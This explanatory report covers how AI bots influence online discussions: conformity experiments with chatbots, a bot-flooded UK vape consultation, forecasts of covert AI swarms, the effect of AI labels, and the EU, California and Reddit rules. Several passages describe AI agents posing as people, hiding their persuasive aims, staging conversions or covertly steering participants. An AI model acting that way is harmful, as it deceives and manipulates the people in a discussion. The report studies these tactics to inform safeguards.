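Suppose five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. They are independent if one judge's mistakes don't make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least three of them are right.

| Judges who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 36.0% |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 30.9% |
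| At least three | Sum of the above | 83.7% |

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Five copies of one judge always give the same answer, so their majority is still right only 70% of the time.

The difference is even larger when all five agree. For a reader who starts out undecided, one judge's answer has a 70% chance of being right, or odds of 7 to 3. If five independent judges give the same answer, the odds rise to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of nearly 99%. The odds stay at 7 to 3 if the five are copies of one judge. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent judges will feel almost certain of an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong.

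Adding copies of a bot to a group of people may not help either. If three people vote independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two copies of an equally accurate bot join them, the figure is still 78%. In a group of two people and three copies, the copies win every vote, so the figure falls to 70%.

Real bots are rarely perfect copies, because a model's output varies from run to run and an operator can give each bot its own persona. But a persona mostly makes a bot sound like a separate person without giving it separate knowledge, and a falsehood the model learned in training will probably appear in all of the bots. Bots that read different documents or run on different models would be more independent. People aren't perfectly independent either, since neighbours may have read the same newspaper article.

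Agreement among bots also needs to be distinguished from the arguments they make. A reader can learn five things from five bots that each point out a different problem with the closure, but can learn the same five things from one bot that lists them all.

### Conformity to robots and chatbots

People may feel pressure to agree with a group of machines even when the machines' agreement proves nothing. Researchers tested this with robots in versions of Asch's line-judging experiment. The results were mixed, according to Sasaki and Inaba's summary in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots, but Salomons and colleagues did find it using a different setup. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

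In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss with chatbots whether public roads should allow self-driving cars and whether violent video games make young people violent. Each person talked with one, three or five bots, which agreed with them on one topic and disagreed on the other. A separate host bot ran the discussion. The scripted arguments were the same for every group size. A single bot presented them all, while three or five bots took turns, so the larger groups added speakers without adding information.

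People with three bots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the bots' view on a six-point scale, while people with one such bot moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five bots did not shift opinions significantly more than one bot did.

People also felt more pressure to agree when there were more bots. On a seven-point scale, those with five bots rated the pressure at 3.8 for self-driving cars and 3.7 for video games, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for those with one. When the researchers asked directly, 3% of people with one bot said they had felt pressure, as did 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. One person with five bots said the bots were like "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of".

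The evidence that several bots make people feel pressured is stronger than the evidence that they change people's opinions. Song and colleagues ran four overlapping analyses, one for each topic and one each for agreeing and disagreeing bots. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the effect of disagreeing bots on felt pressure (*p* ≈ 0.006) would remain significant, but their effect on opinion (*p* ≈ 0.03) would not. Age may explain part of the difference in pressure. People with five bots were on average nearly seven years younger than those with one, and within the five-bot group, younger people reported more pressure. Going by the paper's estimate, the age gap could account for about 0.2 points of the difference.

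The participants knew they were talking to bots, so the pressure didn't depend on deception. But it may have depended on the host. One person felt like an outsider "for a split second" when the host pointed out that "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree". A group of bots might create less pressure without a host to announce that they agree.

More bots did not make people significantly more likely to say they had treated the bots' views as evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as products of the same system and hear their agreement as repetition. If so, people were right not to treat additional bots as additional evidence, but they still felt pressure to agree. The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

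### Whether five bots cause a backlash

Song and colleagues report that more people rejected the bots' arguments when there were five of them, and some moved further away from the bots' view. They suggest that people resisted because the pressure felt like a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves, a response psychologists call reactance. They did not measure reactance, so this is only a possible explanation.

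People's own accounts don't clearly fit it. When the researchers asked people how disagreeing bots had influenced them, 18% of those with one bot described some change of opinion, compared with 29% of those with three and 37% of those with five. Perhaps five bots persuaded some people and annoyed others, which would leave the average shift small. Five agreeing bots also made people's opinions more extreme than three did (by 0.58 points compared with 0.13), although neither figure differed significantly from the 0.25 points with one bot.

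Research with other kinds of agents is mixed too. Sasaki and Inaba cite Fujiwara and colleagues, who found that adding more one-sided persuaders left people feeling more alienated and persuaded fewer of them. They also cite Kantharaju and colleagues, who found that several virtual agents could be more persuasive than one, especially when people watched the agents persuade one another.

### Watching a bot change its mind

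In their own experiment, Sasaki and Inaba used only two bots. One discussed healthy eating with 480 people in Japan and tried to persuade them to eat better. In three of the four conditions, the second bot, called "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'", joined the discussion as someone else to be persuaded. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of these conditions, the researchers changed its instructions in the third of five turns so that it accepted the argument.

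People changed their attitudes more when Yuu gave in than when they talked to the persuader alone, and they became more receptive at the moment Yuu agreed. The effect was largest when Yuu had chatted with them beforehand about everyday habits such as sleep or exercise. When Yuu chatted with them but never agreed with the persuader, they changed their attitudes less. This resembles Asch's finding that people conform less when one other member dissents.

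Both bots ran on GPT-4.1, and Yuu would have agreed in the third turn however weak the arguments were, so its change of position was not evidence that the advice was good. Conformity may not explain the whole effect, though. Yuu could give reasons when it agreed and keep raising objections when it didn't, so people may have responded to what it said about food as well as to whether it agreed.

The procedure may also have made Yuu's reaction unusually noticeable. Before the discussion, participants practised judging whether a bot had accepted an argument, and had to get at least seven of ten examples right. Members of an ordinary forum get no such training. The topic was also easy to agree on, since few people object to balanced meals in principle. People may be much less inclined to follow a bot that changes sides on a more divisive topic, such as euthanasia.

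An operator could still stage such a conversion on a forum. One account would argue for the street closure, and another would pose as a worried shopkeeper who is gradually persuaded. Readers might find the shopkeeper more convincing than a second supporter, because a person who changes sides seems to have weighed the arguments.

### The vape consultation

The bots in these experiments didn't hide that they were bots, but a covert group of bots can also make an opinion look more popular than it is. A recent example comes from a UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping that ran from October to December 2023. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes a study of the consultation that Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.

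According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), bots submitted 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. Almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and removing them reversed the result.

| | Responses | View on restricting disposable vapes |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 118,756 | 81.3% against |
| Without the bots | 27,921 | 79.6% in favour |

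If nearly all the genuine respondents answered this question, supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly 17,000, and a campaign with a fifth as many fake responses would have produced a tie.

The UK government identified the bots because their data didn't match the path people take through the online form. Many responses were also duplicates, sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that Maani and Gilmore could not check this classification, because the health department didn't release the technical data. They could not identify who sent the responses either. They consider a coordinated campaign likely and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass responses before, but they have no evidence that it organised these.

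It is also unclear whether the bots used AI. *The Guardian* called them AI bots, but the study doesn't specify what technology produced them. Nearly all answered just three multiple-choice questions and none wrote a comment, so a simple script could have submitted their answers.

Maani and Gilmore say this appears to be the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation, but a similar case was reported in the US in 2018. Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* describes a bot that submitted 255,000 comments against vaping to the Food and Drug Administration in four days. Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* (2018) says the comments were unsigned and followed four templates. These reports rely on a watchdog group called Regulator Watch and on the vaping press, so the British case is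 better documented. The fake American comments favoured tighter rules, so the tactic isn't confined to one side.

Human responses can lack independence too. Bot Mutiny notes that 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging came through organised campaigns. If a real person chose to send each one, these responses show how many people the campaigns could mobilise, but not that each person had studied the policy.

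Unlike participants in a group discussion, people who respond to a consultation normally don't see one another's answers, so the fake responses could mislead officials but had little chance to persuade or discourage other respondents. The government excluded the fake responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

### Networks of AI-run accounts

A more advanced network would take part in conversations and adapt to people's reactions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call such a network a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

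The variety is meant to make the accounts look independent. Older bot networks often repeated the same text, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could pose as a retired driver, a parent and a cyclist who each oppose the street closure for different reasons and post at different times of day. It could also like posts to make them look popular. If it stayed in a community for months, it might change how members talk, as bots did in the tangram game once they made up a large enough share of the group.

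Most of this is a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a partly different team, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes such swarms from people who use AI to write propaganda and from networks of invented characters that a central operator manages.

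| Development | Evidence as of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bots flood a public consultation | Observed, but it is not known whether they used AI |
| Propagandists use AI to produce more articles | Observed in a state-backed campaign |
| A pro-Kremlin network copies articles across hundreds of websites | Observed, but its apparent aim of influencing AI training data is inferred |
| Small, freely available models write political posts in character | Shown in tests, but not in a coordinated campaign |
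| Autonomous swarms run influence operations at scale | Forecast |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and AI to run such networks together before fully autonomous swarms appear. People would supply local knowledge, strategy and access to established accounts, while AI would translate, vary the messages and keep each character consistent. This seems likely because a local organiser knows which neighbourhood grievances matter and a model can turn them into hundreds of different comments.

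Producing more posts doesn't guarantee more influence. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues discuss the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which people ran the accounts. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such an operation cheaper and let it respond faster, but it would still need to reach people who didn't already agree with it.

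A false majority may also mislead people who never see the original posts. In the Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that those online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape offline debate. A radio host could mistake a bot network's posts for national opinion and repeat them to listeners who cannot check the accounts. Low internet use also limits the network's reach, because local broadcasters and community leaders may question the claims before passing them on.

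### How a false majority can silence people

A network of bots can change a discussion without changing anyone's mind. If people tend to keep quiet when they feel outnumbered, as the spiral of silence predicts, the bots only have to make them think they are outnumbered. Suppose six of the ten active members in the street debate support the closure and four oppose it. Someone then adds four covert bots that oppose it.

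| Stage | Accounts in favour | Accounts against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bots | 6 | 4 |
| Four bots join | 6 | 8 |
| Two supporters stop posting | 4 | 8 |
| Moderators remove the bots | 4 | 4 |

A private vote among the ten members would be six to four in favour at every stage, so comparing their opinions before and after would show no effect. But the discussion looks evenly split even after the moderators have removed every bot, because the two supporters haven't come back.

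None of the studies described above measured this kind of silence. Song, Tan and colleagues measured people's opinions and how much pressure they felt, but the host asked every participant for their view, so people had little chance to stay quiet. Sasaki and Inaba also had people take part in a set number of turns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that doubts about who is real could, under certain conditions, drive people into private groups or silence.

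The experiment with one, three or five bots supports one step in the process, since some people felt pressure to agree with the bots even though they knew they were bots. But about 80% of those who faced five bots said they felt no pressure, and feeling pressure doesn't necessarily make people keep quiet. Someone who feels outnumbered may post more, to show that the other side has opponents.

Researchers would have to let people choose whether to post to measure silence directly. They could ask for everyone's opinion privately, show some people a thread with a false majority against them and others an evenly divided thread, and count how many in each group post. A second private survey would distinguish people who had changed their minds from those who had only kept quiet. Participants would need to consent beforehand to a discussion that might include bots, and knowing this could make them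 doubt the majority.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that networks of AI accounts could also harass journalists, politicians or researchers until they withdraw from public life. Targets might leave to escape the abuse even if they know that most people support them.

People may also stop trusting real majorities once they learn that false ones exist. The same paper suggests that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason. If moderators announced finding four bots that opposed the street closure, supporters could dismiss the four genuine opponents as bots too, and those opponents might then stop posting.

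## Labels, limits and rules for bots in discussions

Removing covert bots may not bring back the people who stopped posting because of them, so forums also need safeguards that work during a discussion. Each safeguard solves only some of the problems. An AI label prevents people from mistaking a bot for a person, but a labelled bot can still write so much that others hold back. Limiting the length of a bot's messages leaves people more time to reply, but a short question can frame a debate as effectively as a long one.

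### Two purposes of an AI label

Labelling a bot has two purposes. The first is to respect people's right to know what they are talking to. Someone may not want to describe a miscarriage to a program, or spend an evening arguing with one, but they can't make that choice if they think the bot is a person. The second is to weaken the bot's influence, on the assumption that people will be more sceptical of a machine.

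A label can give people a fair choice about whether to read a bot's argument without making the argument less persuasive. Suppose a labelled bot in the street debate says that fire engines need the street to reach the hospital, and a resident sees the label, decides to read on and changes their mind. That is fine if the claim is true, but if the bot made it up, the resident needed a correction, which a label doesn't provide.

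Experiments suggest that labels rarely weaken persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some people saw a label crediting an expert AI model, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, yet their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more.

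Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label told many readers something new. However, the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which can be convincing whoever presents them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for messages that sound personal, which would include the life stories that peer-like bots tell.

### Disclosing what a bot is trying to do

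*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared a plain AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no label, and others saw the bot labeled as AI on a card before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label and read the bot's instructions, which included the side it would take and an order to hide its aim.

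| What people saw | Shift towards the bot's side (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label had little chance of working, because at least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore shows that labelling an obvious bot changes little, but it can't show how a label affects people who had taken the bot for a person.

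People who read the bot's instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. It isn't clear which part of the disclosure made them wary. They may have reacted to the order to hide the bot's aim, in which case a bot that openly takes a side would lose less of its influence.

They also thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their aims voluntarily. A campaign could also lie about its aims. A forum could still require a label such as "AI, posting for the campaign against the closure", which would give readers much more information than "AI" alone. How well this would work in a group is uncertain, since the experiment tested only private chats.

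### Labels and trust

Labels have clearer effects on how people judge a text than on whether it changes their minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. A research review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed the arguments to AI instead of a human. This doesn't contradict the finding by Gallegos and colleagues, who compared people's opinions before and after reading, because people can judge an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion.

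Warnings can lower trust without making people much less likely to follow advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to flatter and agree with its users. A basic AI label changed none of the perceptions measured. Labels that warned about the flattery reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how susceptible people were to the AI's advice.

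Labels can also make people doubt true claims that AI helped to present, and believe misleading AI content that has no label, according to research reviewed in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On a forum where only honest operators label their bots, readers may conclude that every other account belongs to a person. The same review reports that people may engage less with labelled content, which gives operators another reason to leave the label off.

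In a group discussion, labels could help readers judge how many people hold each view, an effect these experiments didn't measure. If four bots join the street debate against the closure, readers could leave them out of the count. This might keep supporters of the closure from feeling outnumbered, though in the experiment with one, three or five bots, some people felt pressure even when they knew they were dealing with bots. People may also argue back less when a bot is labelled, as they did in Tomaino and Jung's experiments.

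At least a label needn't make a useful bot less useful, as Vuk and colleagues found with ArgumentBot.

### Limits on how a bot takes part

Designers can also limit what a bot does. The evidence for such limits varies, and every limit has a cost.

| Limit | Problem it mainly addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter messages | Holding back, persuasion | Partly tested, together with slower replies or different models | Less detail for people who need it |
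| A cap on the bot's share of messages | Holding back | Proposed; some experiments had a cap but did not vary it | New posts may go unanswered |
| Speaking after the humans | Holding back, framing | Partly tested, in spoken discussions | The reply may come after people have left |
| Asking instead of asserting | Holding back, persuasion | Partly tested, with mixed results | Questions can hide assumptions |
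| No invented life story | Mistaken identity, persuasion | Partly tested | People may share fewer stories of their own |
| Letting members mute or summon the bot | Holding back, framing | Partly tested, in pairs | Members have to agree on when to use it |

The case for shorter messages rests partly on the contest with elite debaters, where the AI had to reply more slowly as well as more briefly. A forum that limits only length may therefore get a smaller benefit. A strict limit would also inconvenience someone who asks the bot to explain a planning document.

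A cap on bot messages is harder to design than it sounds. If bots may write at most a fifth of the messages in a thread, a bot can't post until people have written four, so it could never answer a post that everyone else has ignored. Applying the cap to the whole forum would solve this, but bots could then use up their allowance in one heated thread.

Making bots wait for people to speak first has a similar problem. In the Thanksgiving experiment, when a reply took more than five minutes, the student waiting for it had typically left. A bot that always waits may also get the last word, which could make its message look like a conclusion.

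Questions can contain assumptions, like the one about balancing safety against the needs of local shops. The questioning bot in the charity experiment still affected how groups split the money. A rule that bots may only ask questions would therefore do little about framing unless someone also checked what the questions assume.

Banning invented life stories seems to have small drawbacks by comparison. In the Thanksgiving experiment, bots without personas left only slightly more students unanswered than bots with them. The ban would remove false personal evidence of the kind the r/ChangeMyView bots posted. But people may tell a bot more about themselves when it appears to confide in them, so members of a support group might be less open under the ban.

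### Testing an agent's place in the group

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* compared three ways of including an AI agent in a discussion. Eighteen pairs of people who already knew each other held three video discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes. They chose pizzas for a school celebration, planned a course on global citizenship and decided which spaces to prioritize in a school on Mars.

An AI agent called Lisa, which spoke aloud, was available in each discussion. The researchers gave both people a starting preference and, without telling them, gave Lisa one too. Lisa then tried to nudge them towards it. Each pair tried all three arrangements:

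| Arrangement | Lisa's place | People's control |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | At the table, free to speak during silences | No button, so they had to manage Lisa by talking |
| Peripheral | At the edge, able only to raise a hand | A button to invite Lisa in or send it out |
| Breakout | In a separate private room for each person | Each person chose when to visit Lisa |

Lisa supplied many of the new ideas in the Roundtable and Breakout discussions. In the Peripheral discussions, people often came up with ideas before inviting Lisa in, and Lisa mostly reworked those ideas. This is the best evidence here for having a bot speak after the humans, because people had already framed the discussion when Lisa joined.

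When Lisa was at the table, people challenged it together, and one sceptical person could get the other to question it too. But they were more polite to Lisa than they would have been in private. One person explained, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans". People often asked for Lisa's opinion when the conversation slowed, which gave it more chances to push its preference.

In the Peripheral discussions, the button gave people less control over the AI agent, Lisa, than one might expect. Lisa's raised hand made them curious, so most invited it in earlier than they had intended. Someone who sent it out might have to explain why, as when one person asked, "Why'd you kick her out?" People sometimes gave in to avoid friction.

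In the Breakout discussions, people could choose which of Lisa's ideas to bring back to their partner, but they often didn't notice it was steering them. One pair had agreed to build the course around cultural experiences. After talking to Lisa separately, they came back focused on trade, which shaped the rest of their discussion. People also used Lisa against each other. In one pair, both partners privately asked it for help defeating the other's argument. Keeping a bot out of the shared discussion may therefore move its influence into private conversations, where nobody else can challenge it.

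People's own ratings are less clear. Those with strong starting preferences said they checked the validity of Lisa's input most carefully in the Peripheral discussions. They also reported making more effort in the Roundtable discussions. The paper gives *p* = 0.046 for the overall difference in effort, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.056, just short of significance. People's ratings of Lisa's influence on their final decision did not differ significantly between the arrangements. The Peripheral arrangement was the most popular overall.

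The study changed Lisa's place and people's control at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. Lisa waited for three seconds of silence before speaking uninvited and could take only two such turns in a row. These limits didn't vary, so the study doesn't show whether they helped.

Muting would work differently on a forum, where each member could hide the bot without asking anyone. That would avoid the awkwardness of sending it out, but members would see different versions of the discussion, and some would read replies to messages they had hidden. The researchers have so far only proposed another solution, an agent that withdraws by itself when people stop engaging with it.

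### The EU's disclosure duty

The European Union's *Art. 50 AI Act* requires providers, meaning those that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI. The main exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A grace period that ended on 2 December did not delay this duty, because it covered only the machine-readable marking of AI content by older systems.

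The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems the duty covers. People must get a clear notice by their first interaction, and calling the bot an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms of use is not enough. The bot must also disclose what it is when someone asks, and an AI agent should say whom it is acting for. Providers can rely on the exception only when there is "almost no doubt left", which would rule out most bots that join a forum under a human name. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

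Several cases remain outside the duty to announce a bot:

- **Pasted answers.** If a person posts an AI's answer, readers aren't interacting directly with the AI.
- **Platforms.** A site that only carries other people's bot posts has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to preserve labels.
- **Simple scripts.** Rule-based automatic replies don't count as AI systems.
- **Research.** Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt, so a repeat of the r/ChangeMyView experiment might not have to disclose its bots. Research ethics rules would still apply.

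Article 50 also requires organisations and professionals to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals who use AI for non-professional purposes are exempt, and a message in a small closed chat group doesn't count as published. So a resident who pastes AI-written arguments into the street debate would usually not have to label them, but a company that did the same without reviewing them might.

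The law is less clear about people who read a bot's posts but never reply. The duty to announce a bot protects people who interact with it, and reading a thread may not count as interaction. Labeling every message from the bot would avoid the problem.

These disclosure duties don't limit how many bots can join a discussion or how much they can write. The notice must say that the bot is an AI, but it doesn't have to say that the bot is trying to persuade people. In the chatbot experiment, however, disclosing the aim to persuade made much more difference than disclosing that the bot was an AI.

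### California's bot law

California's law is older and narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to influence a vote or a commercial sale, but only if the person using it intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

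The law would not cover a covert bot in the street debate if the council decided the matter without an election. Even before a referendum, a bot posing as a resident might be legal if everything it said about the street was true, because its operator could deny intending to deceive people about the content.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account where almost none of the activity comes from a person, so an account that a program runs overnight and its owner runs during the day may not count as one.

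Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* notes that the law exempts the service providers of online platforms and gives individuals no direct right to sue. A broader bill that failed would have required bots to disclose themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked what they were, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025).

In September 2026, California's governor signed a law on customer service chatbots. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). Another law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person might think they were human. Neither law sets a general rule for bots that join public debates.

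### Reddit's labels

Platforms can go further than the law. In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy headlined "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "[App]" label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March, and that Reddit would keep removing accounts that break its rules.

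Shrivastava (2026) explains in *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human* that Reddit asks users to verify that a human runs their account without seeking their real-world identity. This protects people who use the site anonymously to discuss an illness or an abusive partner. The drawback is that a person could pass the check and then let a program write the posts.

The policy will work best for developers willing to register their bots. Covert operators have no reason to register, so Reddit has to find their accounts itself. Because the label applies to accounts, it also doesn't mark AI answers that ordinary members paste in.

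### What happened when sites banned AI answers

A forum can also ban AI-generated content altogether. Stack Overflow's moderators did so days after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) describes the ban as a temporary measure that later won overwhelming support from users. The company let each site in its network, Stack Exchange, choose its own policy. Only some banned AI content, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

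Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, used forums that did not ban AI-generated content to estimate what would have happened without a ban in the forums that did. They found that bans reduced the number and quality of questions and answers, and that fewer questions were resolved.

The fall in quality is surprising because the banned AI answers were worse than average, so removing them should have raised the average. Wang and Zheng infer that people partly replaced the AI answers with human answers that were even worse. They also found that fewer and weaker answers discouraged people from asking questions, especially good ones.

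Other studies of the bans disagree on some of this. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* found that people asked more questions after a ban, but a smaller share got a satisfactory answer in the expected time. Both changes appeared only in communities outside science and technology. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit and found fewer posts and first-time contributors after the ban, but longer answers with more upvotes. The answers may have improved because people tried harder, or because less skilled contributors had left.

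AI bans weren't randomly assigned to communities, which may explain some of the disagreement. A community might have banned AI because poor AI answers were already driving people away. ChatGPT was also becoming popular, so some people may have stopped posting because they could ask it directly. The effect of Stack Overflow's ban is especially hard to estimate because the ban came so soon after ChatGPT's release.

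The bans mainly targeted people who posted AI-generated answers under their own names, so they are only indirect evidence about banning bots. A forum could prohibit undisclosed AI text but still allow one labelled bot to answer posts that nobody else has answered. If the AI answers had been filling gaps, as Wang and Zheng's results suggest, this exception might avoid some of the damage.

Any ban also needs people to enforce it. Members are poor at recognising AI text, so strict enforcement would catch human writers too. r/ChangeMyView's ban on AI comments didn't stop the covert experiment there. Enforcement often falls to volunteers, who may refuse to do it if they have no say in the rules. The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* describes how Stack Exchange's owner introduced policies on AI content without consulting its moderators, and many of them suspended their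 work in protest.
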